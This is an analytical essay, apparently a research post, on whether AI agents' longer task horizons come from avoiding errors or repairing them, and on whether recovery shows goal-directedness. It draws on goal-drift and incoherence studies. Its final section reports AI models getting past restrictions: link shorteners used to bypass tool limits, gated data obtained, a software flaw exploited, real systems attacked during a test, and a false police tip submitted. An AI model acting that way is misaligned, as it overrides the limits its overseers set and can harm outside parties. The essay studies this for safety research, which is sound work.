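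Some of the improvement may also be one kind of failure replacing another. An agent that gives up instead of repeating a useless command wastes less time, but it still hasn't repaired anything. Together, repeating failed actions and giving up early caused 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32. However, an agent can give up early without having made an error, so we can't count all of these as failed recoveries.

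The biggest limitation is that the sample includes only failed runs. If o1 made twenty mistakes on a task, fixed them all and passed, nobody counted that run. The sample can show what still makes an agent fail, but not how it succeeds. Both models are also about two years old or more, so the count is now mostly useful as a record of one crude kind of failure becoming rarer.

### Splitting the improvement in two

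ReInBench, the dataset of errors labeled in ordinary runs, is more useful here because it includes both the errors that agents repaired and the ones they didn't. Three of its models attempted nearly the same set of desktop tasks. Duan and colleagues don't divide the improvement between fewer errors and better repair, but we can do so from their counts. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the other three:

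| Model | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Errors per run | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many errors unrepaired per run as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it made fewer errors and repaired a larger share of them (65.9%, compared with 45.6%). Making fewer errors would alone have cut the number left unrepaired by a factor of 1.9, to 0.55 per run. Repairing a larger share would alone have cut it by a factor of 1.6, to 0.66 per run. Multiplied together, these factors give the threefold fall.

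Since the two factors multiply, we can measure each one's share of the improvement by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On a log scale, fewer errors account for 58% of the improvement and better repair for 42%.

In the simple model of how error and repair rates combine, cutting the rate of unrepaired errors to a third triples the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon in human minutes wouldn't necessarily triple, because the same proportional increase in human time isn't always equally hard for AI to gain, as Nguyen and Fithian found.

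Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but repaired a smaller share of them (60.9%), and it ended up with slightly fewer unrepaired errors per run. About 73% of its advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from making fewer errors. So there doesn't seem to be one standard way for models to reach a similar number of unrepaired errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer model, carried out fewer repairs per run than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.67 against 0.88, because it had fewer errors to repair. But repairs made a larger difference to its results. Without them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had 1.8 times as many errors outstanding, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have had 2.9 times as many. How often an agent visibly recovers therefore does not show how much recovery contributes to the result.

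### How far to trust the split

If every error were independent, chance alone could move the 58% by about ten percentage points in either direction. Errors come in clusters, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The choice of runs may also have affected the result. Duan and colleagues selected 360 runs by each Claude model, then dropped those with incomplete or inconsistent labels, which removed 56 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs and 21 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If long runs full of mistakes are the hardest to label, the older model's true error count was higher than 1.93 per run, and making fewer errors explains more of the newer model's advantage.

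The table also gives errors per run, not per step, so an agent that needs fewer steps may make fewer errors without being more reliable at each step. METR remarks that agents often write code in one go where people work by trial and error, and newer agents may do this more than older ones. That would still be a way of avoiding errors. But METR was comparing agents with people on tasks the agents completed, so its remark doesn't show that newer agents work this way more often than older ones did.

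Good repair can also prevent errors. If the charity's agent notices the scrambled spreadsheet at once, it won't go on to write a letter thanking the retired teacher for £40,000, and labelers will count one error where they might have counted several. The calculation counts this reduction as the agent making fewer errors, although repair was responsible.

A more serious problem is that the two models' errors probably weren't equally hard to repair, because a better model tends to stop making the easy ones first. In the earlier example of two models attempting the same tasks, the stronger model was better at repairing both easy and hard errors, but it left a larger share of its errors unrepaired (13 of 20, against 58 of 100 for the weaker one). The same calculation would give fewer errors 108% of the credit and better repair minus 8%.

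Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than its predecessor did, even though those errors were probably harder to repair, so it may have become better at repair by more than a factor of 1.6. ReInBench provides some evidence that errors differ in how hard they are to repair. Duan and colleagues trained a system called ReCoF to predict whether an agent would recover from an error, given the task and the last few steps up to the error. It was right between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on the model, which is noticeably better than always guessing the more common outcome. Evidently, some errors can be recognized as harder to recover from at the time the agent makes them.

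Comparing the models on the same tasks removes part of this problem. On tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 repaired 52.7%. The repair factor between the two Claude models stays at 1.6. The factor between Kimi and the older Claude model falls from 1.4 to 1.2, so Kimi's higher overall rate came partly from making its errors on different tasks. All three models took a median of two steps to recover on the shared tasks, so the models that repaired more of their errors typically did not repair them faster.

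None of this shows how agents came to finish tasks that take a person a week. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a task with fifty times as much work as those in ReInBench and kept making errors at the same rate, it would make about 51. If every unrepaired error were fatal, an agent would need to make errors about 73 times less often to succeed half the time without repairing any, or repair 98.6% of them if it made errors just as often. The newest agents have presumably become much better at both avoiding and repairing errors, but two models from 2025 are a poor guide to how much each improvement contributed.

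### Success grew more than awareness

OS-RecoveryEval, which had agents continue from their own failed runs, gives a different impression. From a fresh start, GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks and OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1%, but GPT 5.5 noticed its errors only 17.5 percentage points more often (37.7% against 20.2%). Kimi-K3's completion rate was 48.8 points higher than EvoCUA-32B's, but it noticed errors only 2.8 points more often.

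Hu and colleagues argue from this that companies train agents mainly on clean examples, which teach them to do tasks but not to notice when something has gone wrong. Across the six agents, those that were better at completing tasks did tend to be better at noticing errors (rank correlation 0.94) and recovering from them (0.89). But agents that differ this much in general ability would probably rank similarly on most tests, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences.

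In the simple model, avoiding errors could account for nearly all the progress. An agent that succeeds 5.1% of the time has an average of about three fatal errors per run, and one that succeeds 85.0% of the time has 0.16, an 18-fold difference. The recovery rates measured in the test, 0.4% for OpenCUA-72B and 21.7% for GPT 5.5, would explain a factor of only 1.3, or about 8% of the gap on a log scale.

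But the test used only failed runs, so those rates almost certainly understate how often the agents, especially GPT 5.5, recover in ordinary work. Suppose GPT 5.5 ordinarily repairs 80% of its errors and OpenCUA-72B repairs almost none. Repair would then explain a factor of five, or 55% of the gap. Both answers are compatible with the published results, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of improvement mattered more.

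The figures for noticing errors are hard to compare too, because each agent faced its own mistakes. Slips, which are usually easy to see, made up 20.1% of the failed states from the three weaker agents and 9.7% of those from the three stronger ones. GPT 5.5 had to notice subtler mistakes than OpenCUA-72B did, and might have done far better if it had been given OpenCUA-72B's mistakes instead.

The training experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence that an agent can improve at tasks just by avoiding errors. Training a weak model on error-free successes improved its success rate but not its recovery rate. However, training it on repair improved its success rate more, so this experiment doesn't favor error avoidance as the explanation for longer horizons either.

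### Work without clear feedback

Agents might do well on METR's tasks largely because failing tests reveal their mistakes. Without such tests, a mistake can go undetected for a long time. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues studied, planning and perception mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the final step.

If longer horizons came mostly from agents using feedback to repair their errors, we would expect agents to do much worse where feedback is slow or unclear. If they came mostly from agents making fewer errors, poor feedback should matter less because there would be less to repair.

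Agents are weaker on tasks that depend on judgment. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update. One was designing evaluations, and METR's staff didn't find the agents' designs useful. Faisal writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a grade of "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

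METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. One would expect this from an agent that keeps working until the tests pass and doesn't notice problems that no test covers.

Another good explanation is that agents do worse without clear feedback because they make more mistakes on that kind of work, whether or not they are any worse at repairing them. Companies train models by reinforcement learning mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as code and math. That training could make models less likely to err on those problems and leave them about as error-prone as before on everything else. METR also has only a few judgment tasks, and a bad evaluation design may not contain any particular wrong step that an agent could have fixed.

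An older result is evidence against the view that feedback explains most of the improvement. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. If clear feedback had been driving progress, we would expect slower improvement on the messy tasks.

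They may have done so since. Faisal reports that Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the 80% time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures more than thirty times as long, and Naam thinks the gap has roughly tripled since June. But employees' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, including how much an agent has to know about the company, so the widening gap doesn't measure what feedback contributes.

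Agents' weakness without feedback makes it more likely that repair matters a great deal on software tasks. But it is weak evidence of how much repair contributed to the *growth* in horizons, because agents could have relied on failing tests just as heavily in 2024.

### An experiment that would separate them

The cleanest approach would be to give several generations of one company's models the same scaffold and the same tasks, which would take a person anywhere from a few minutes to several days. Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced a run, or whether the run had succeeded, would mark the first serious error in each one.

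The researchers could then fit two curves for each model. The first would be METR's usual curve. For the second, they would count a run as a success only if the agent finished the task without making a serious error. This curve would cross 50% at the agent's error-free horizon, which is the horizon it would have if it could never repair a serious error.

Suppose the usual horizon grew from one hour to 16 hours between two models, while the error-free horizon grew from 30 minutes to one hour. Fewer errors would then account for a factor of two, and better repair for the remaining factor of eight. If the error-free horizon had instead grown from 30 minutes to eight hours, repair would have doubled both models' horizons, and all the growth would have come from fewer errors.

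Labelers would have to agree on which errors are serious, and existing studies show that this is difficult. They could check their judgments by restarting the agent many times from just before each supposed error and from just after it. If the agent succeeded equally often from both points, either the error was harmless or the agent reliably repairs it. Preventing the agent from undoing the error would help distinguish these two cases.

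The researchers would also have to deal with stronger models making harder errors. They could do this by saving the state of the computer after every serious error, including those the agent went on to fix, and giving each saved state to every model. In the example with 100 and 20 errors, this would produce the following results:

| | Left unrepaired by the weaker model | Left unrepaired by the stronger model |
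|---|---|---|
| The weaker model's 100 errors | 58 | 35 |
| The stronger model's 20 errors | 16.4 | 13 |

Better repair now accounts for a factor of 1.7 on the weaker model's errors and 1.3 on the stronger model's, or between 16% and 34% of the total improvement. The simpler calculation had put its share below zero. The result is a range because how much an agent gains from better repair depends on which errors it has to repair.

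Finally, the researchers could rerun everything with the automatic tests hidden from the agents. If this shortened the error-free horizon, the agents had been using the tests to avoid mistakes, perhaps by reading them to find out exactly what the code should do. If it shortened only the usual horizon, they had been using the tests to find and repair mistakes.

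## Whether recovery shows that an agent wants an outcome

Agents repair many of their errors, whether or not that explains much of their progress. These repairs alone don't show that the agents want to finish their tasks, in Soares's behaviorist sense. Some systems recover very well but want almost nothing, and at least one has finished a very long task without making a wrong move.

### Recovery without much wanting

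When a computer sends a file over the internet, a program cuts the file into packets and resends any packet that the receiving computer doesn't confirm in time. Suppose the network loses 1% of packets at random and the program tries each packet up to five times. After a first loss, the program fails only if the next four attempts also fail, which happens once in a hundred million times, so its recovery rate is 99.999999%. GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of its failed states in OS-RecoveryEval, but the packet program's higher rate is no reason to think that it wants things more than GPT 5.5 does.

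An error-correcting code can correct errors without sending anything again. The simplest one sends each binary digit three times, and the receiver takes the majority, so a garbled 101 is read as 1. If noise flips two of the three digits, the receiver gets the wrong answer and continues.

Someone defending Soares has a good reply to both examples. The definition in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* requires a system to bring about its outcome "despite a wide variety of obstacles", and each of these systems can handle only one. If someone cuts the cable, the packet program can't find another connection. Like the marble in the bowl, it is at most a very weak case of wanting. This seems right, but it means a high recovery rate is not by itself evidence of wanting. We also need to know how many kinds of error the agent can fix and how many ways it can fix them.

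A harder case is an agent that fixes whatever a failing test reports. In the online shop, it would run the tests, read the first failure, change the code until that failure went away, and start again. It could repair date formats, missing files and bad arithmetic, using methods that nobody listed in advance. But if the invoice test wrongly expected the day and month in the old order, the agent would put the bug back.

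The defender can fairly answer that this agent does want a clean set of test results. But if someone swapped in the tests for a different shop, the agent would start turning one shop into the other. The test file sets its target, much as the dial sets a thermostat's. The agent's recoveries are therefore good evidence of what it will do with those tests in place, but they tell us little about what it would pursue without them.

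### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to make every move correctly.

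The MAKER system used a fresh call to the model for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the position that would result. MAKER repeated each prompt until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because those were more often wrong.

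If a single answer is right with probability p, a winning answer needs a lead of k votes, and the task has s moves, then the chance of a perfect solution is

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

This assumes that errors are independent and that there is only one possible wrong answer for each move. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, it has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual run, one awkward move took 18 rounds of voting.

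MAKER finished a task of more than a million steps without a wrong move ever reaching the puzzle, so it had nothing to recover from. It probably wouldn't have recovered if it had needed to. The usual rule for an even number of disks is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along (from A to B, B to C, or C to A) and making the only legal move with another disk. With two disks on peg A, this puts both on peg C in three moves. But if someone shifts the small disk from B to C after the first move, a system that keeps following the rule will return to the same position every six moves and never reach the target, even if it can follow the rule for a million moves without error.

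MAKER did correct errors. With about three answers per move and one in a thousand wrong, the system would have outvoted about 3,000 wrong answers. But the voting works like the majority rule in the error-correcting code. It masks bad answers before they do any damage, and no part of it checks whether the puzzle is getting closer to a solution.

A better reply is that the puzzle contains no surprises. Soares's argument is about a world that keeps producing obstacles nobody foresaw, but in the Towers of Hanoi the right move is always known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt so that they could study how well models carry out a plan separately from how well they devise one. This meant that people had done any steering the task required before the first move.

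So recovery isn't necessary for finishing long tasks in general, though it might be for the tasks Soares had in mind. Meyerson and colleagues hope to extend their method to work on the scale of whole organizations. If somebody could cut a drug discovery project into steps that small, a system with very little wanting might complete it. But a failed experiment can make the remaining steps pointless, and then a person or another model has to plan new ones. The defender will say that we should look for wanting in that planner. That reply is legitimate only if we can disturb the planner too and see whether it returns to the same target. Otherwise, anyone could rescue the argument from any counterexample by claiming that the wanting is somewhere else.

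### Local repair and target-directed repair

Most long tasks involve *subgoals*, intermediate results that matter because they help with the final target. *Local repair* restores the subgoal that the agent was working on when things went wrong. *Target-directed repair* starts from what the final target now requires, so it may restore the same subgoal or drop it and pursue the target another way.

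The charity's agent sorted the donors alphabetically to make the letters easier to write. When it discovers that the spreadsheet is scrambled, a local repair would be to download the records and sort them again correctly. A target-directed repair might be to skip the sorting, since the letters don't have to be in any order, and take each donor's total directly from the bank.

Soares argues that agents get through long tasks by returning to the same final target, so his argument predicts only target-directed repair. An agent capable only of local repair, which always returns to its latest subgoal, would do well for as long as its plan stayed good. Suppose a plan has 20 subgoals, and each has an independent 5% chance of turning out to be impossible or useless. The whole plan survives 36% of the time (0.95^20), and such an agent can't do better than that, even if it repairs every error it makes.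 With 100 subgoals, its limit is 0.6%. An agent that finishes long, unpredictable projects much more often than its original plans survive must be doing something more than local repair.

Existing studies of recovery weren't designed to separate the two, but some of the behavior they describe is easy to sort:

| Behavior | What the agent returns to | As evidence of wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping a city in the correct box | Its last subgoal | Weak |
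| Correcting a post but leaving the false memo behind it | The appearance of success | Against |
| Working on the wrong problem for 21 more steps | A subgoal that no longer helps | Against |
| Giving up while another route is open | Nothing | Against |
| Reporting lost records and stopping when no route is left | Nothing | Neutral |
| Dropping a restaurant search and opening the user's past orders | The final target, by a new route | For |

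Quick fixes are the most common recoveries and the hardest to interpret. When Duan and colleagues' agents recovered on desktop tasks, half of the recoveries took two steps or fewer, which leaves little time for changing routes. Most of these repairs therefore probably just restored the last subgoal. But that is often the fastest way back to the target, so an agent that cared only about the target would make many of the same repairs, and they provide very little evidence either way.

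Symptom patching is more informative. If an agent corrects the figures in a post but leaves them wrong in the memo, it is hard to see how it could have been steering toward a correct record of someone's payments, though it might still have been steering toward a post that looked right. Giving up is evidence against an agent wanting an outcome only if the agent could still have succeeded.

The example in the last row is the kind of behavior Soares predicts, but it comes from one run of a model that Hu and colleagues had trained on thousands of repairs.

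### Tests that tell them apart

The most direct test is to block the agent's usual method. Suppose the charity's agent normally downloads the bank's records by clicking a button, and succeeds in 18 runs out of 20. Researchers make the button return a server error, but leave the same figures available in a folder of monthly statements. An agent limited to local repair will click again, reload the page and get stuck. If the agent still succeeds in 15 runs out of 20, it has found another way to reach its target. The researchers should then remove the statements too. An agent steering toward correct letters would report that it can't write them, while an agent steering toward finished letters might make up the totals.

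Researchers could also make the subgoal useless while the target stays valuable. For example, halfway through the agent's repair of the spreadsheet, the treasurer could upload a complete and correct table of totals, and the agent could get a message about it. If the agent goes on repairing the spreadsheet for another 30 steps before writing a letter, it is attached to the subgoal, whereas if it opens the table and starts on the letters, it is following the target. In a second test, researchers could cancel the mailing and leave the spreadsheet broken, so that finishing the repair would serve nothing the charity had asked for.

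Christiano's proposal to change the target needs an extra stage, because an agent can change course when told to and slip back later. Suppose the shop's owner decides halfway through that invoices should put the year first. After the agent makes the change, the researchers restore the old date function without telling it. If the agent puts the year first again, its target has changed with the owner's instructions. If it leaves the old format in place, it may be keeping its original target or continuing the pattern in its own record. The researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the same files and the new instruction to an agent with no history, which would have no old record to copy.

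The last comparison is between the agent's own errors and outside obstacles. Researchers could delete the December donations and prepare two histories, one in which the agent deleted them by mistake and one in which a server fault deleted them, with everything the agent needs for the repair kept the same. If it restores the records in 16 of 20 runs after the server fault but only nine of 20 after its own mistake, then its recovery depends on something besides the target. It may be copying its past errors, as the models without reasoning did in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, or it may still hold the belief that led to the mistake. A third history, in which another agent deleted the records by mistake, would show whether it matters who made the mistake.

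### Agents that lose their target

Nobody seems to have run all of these tests, but studies of *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given, come close to some of them.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents' overall goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, but they first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size. That subgoal then stopped being useful, and the agents had to notice that the fund had reached that size, sell the polluting stocks and buy clean ones.

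Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after only 16 steps. Across the four models, agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. This resembles symptom patching, because the agent takes the correct new actions but leaves the results of its old ones in place.

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with one long message that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word). This caused little drift, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' own responses with random strings, the agents drifted more. The agents seem to have been continuing whatever pattern they found in their history. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call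 it only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, which they told to maximize profit. Over 30 steps, the agents received news and emails that pushed them toward clean stocks. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models kept to profit almost perfectly. Each newer model then took over the fund from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted. If an agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share in the wrong stocks, so it could return to zero by selling them.

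Many of the models that had resisted pressure now failed. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally made the drift worse. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Resisting drift and recovering from it therefore look like different abilities, and Soares's argument is mainly about recovery.

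Some of these failures may have been misunderstandings. GPT-5-mini struggled at first but adhered consistently once it was told explicitly that the budget included the stocks already in the fund. An agent that doesn't know it should sell its old stocks hasn't necessarily lost its target. The results also depended heavily on the setting, as Menon and colleagues found when they moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room.

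After the agent had spent 15 steps maximizing profit, they also rewrote its original instructions to make minimizing emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

Copying explains Qwen's behavior better than a firm target does. Qwen held on to its target after its instructions changed, which could be seen as stubborn wanting, but it also took on another agent's drift when it inherited the fund. In both cases it continued what was already in its history. The GPT models returned to their assigned target after inheriting a bad portfolio and moved to a new target when their instructions changed. That is good evidence of wanting in the behaviorist sense, and of the harmless kind Christiano described,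 in which the want comes from the prompt.

The experiments were small, with 10 runs per condition in the main setting, and they used models from 2025 or earlier. Agents at the end of 2026 may well do better.

### A wrong target or no target

If an agent steers toward the wrong outcome, its failures should resemble one another. If it steers toward nothing in particular, they should differ from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study how models fail. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the results scatter around their average. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

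incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two agents each have to pass two tests in a programming task. One always passes the first test and fails the second, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0%. The other passes each test half the time at random. It passes as many tests on average, but half of its error is variance, so its incoherence is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Failures were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers divided the attempts at each programming task into those with more and fewer actions than usual, the longer attempts were more incoherent, although their average scores were similar. The difficulty of long tasks is therefore not the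 only reason for the pattern.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that repeatedly moves toward the lowest point of a curved surface, much like Flint's square-root program. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to keep aiming for it over many steps. They predict that advanced AI will cause harm more often through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

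This is a problem for Soares's claim that long tasks come with steady targets. An agent that kept returning to one outcome, right or wrong, would tend to end its long runs in the same place, because recovery cancels the differences that errors create. Hägele and colleagues expect error correction to reduce incoherence for this reason. They found that averaging several answers reduced it, and that letting models reason for longer usually reduced it slightly.

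But an agent whose failures are incoherent may still steer very strongly toward the *right* outcome. If an agent passes a test in a share q of its runs, its bias² is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q). These add up to 1 − q, so its incoherence, the share of this total that comes from variance, is q. An agent that passes 99% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 99%, almost the highest possible, though it nearly always reaches its target. An agent that never passes has an incoherence of zero, but it may be unable to do the task.

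The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong target. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that their scoring was close to what people wanted. They worry that where scoring differs from what people want, bias from the badly specified goal could come to dominate as models improve. If an agent wanted only to pass tests and found a way to cheat, a measure based on those tests would record success. The results are therefore decent evidence that a stable wrong target didn't cause these models' failures on clear tasks, but weak evidence about tasks where the feedback is misleading.

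### When the obstacle is a restriction

Blocking an agent's usual route is a good test of steering, but the behavior that passes the test can be dangerous. When the charity's agent can't download the records, we want it to look for another source if the bank's server is down, but to stop and ask if the charity hasn't given it permission. The agent may at first see the same failed download in both cases. Soares's warning about shutdown is the extreme case of this danger.

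Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) listed four kinds of case in which Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction, obtaining data that required a fee or an access token and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for opening web pages. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behavior much less serious than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had reported in July and September.

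The case that the agent wants an outcome is fairly strong here. When a tool refused to open a page, the model found another way to reach it, as a system steering past obstacles would. It did so with different kinds of barrier and by different methods. The September break-ins fit the same description, though the models had less reason for caution. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, their instructions described a simulation cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic reported that the models never deviated from their assigned exercises. When researchers edited the record of one run to make its surroundings look more obviously real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

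Error recovery can also be local repair. A model that uses a link shortener to open a blocked page has restored its last subgoal, reading the page. We don't know whether it would have stopped trying to open the page if the page had stopped mattering to its task. Training that rewards perseverance could easily produce a habit of restoring subgoals, but that origin would be no objection to calling the behavior wanting.

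Some of the cases may not involve a restriction that the model recognized. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while making up example tasks for random web pages and carrying them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Sending the tip was a serious lapse of judgment, but because the model faced no obstacle, it is poor evidence of determination to get past one.

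The models also didn't always keep going. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access. The model took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. In some of the September incidents, according to Anthropic, the models tried to stop the task.

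Only runs in which a restriction blocked Mythos 5 from its target can show how often it respects restrictions. In the 34 runs other than the nine, it may have found the data by permitted means, or failed before breaking the rules would have helped, so these results don't show that it respects restrictions about four times out of five. The models that tried to stop may be better evidence for Byrnes's point that an AI's wish to act with integrity can outweigh its wish to finish the task.

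Researchers could measure this by blocking the same step in an agent's task for two different reasons. In one version, the charity's download fails because of a server fault. In the other, it fails with a notice that the agent isn't authorized to see donors' records. The monthly statements, which contain the same records, are in the same folder both times. If the agent uses the statements in 16 of 20 runs after the fault and 15 of 20 after the notice, it treats the restriction as an ordinary obstacle. If it uses them in 16 runs after the fault but only one after the notice, it is still good at getting past obstacles but doesn't treat the charity's refusal as one.

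The researchers could then repeat the version with the notice after the charity has cancelled the mailing. An agent that still opened the statements would show a habit of local repair, since the records could no longer help it write any letters. That would be weaker evidence that it wants an outcome, but it would not make the agent safe, because an agent that habitually finds another way in can break into a server as easily as one with a long-term plan. The difference would matter more for shutdown, because an agent that only restores its latest subgoal has less reason to resist being switched off than one that keeps returning to a goal months away.
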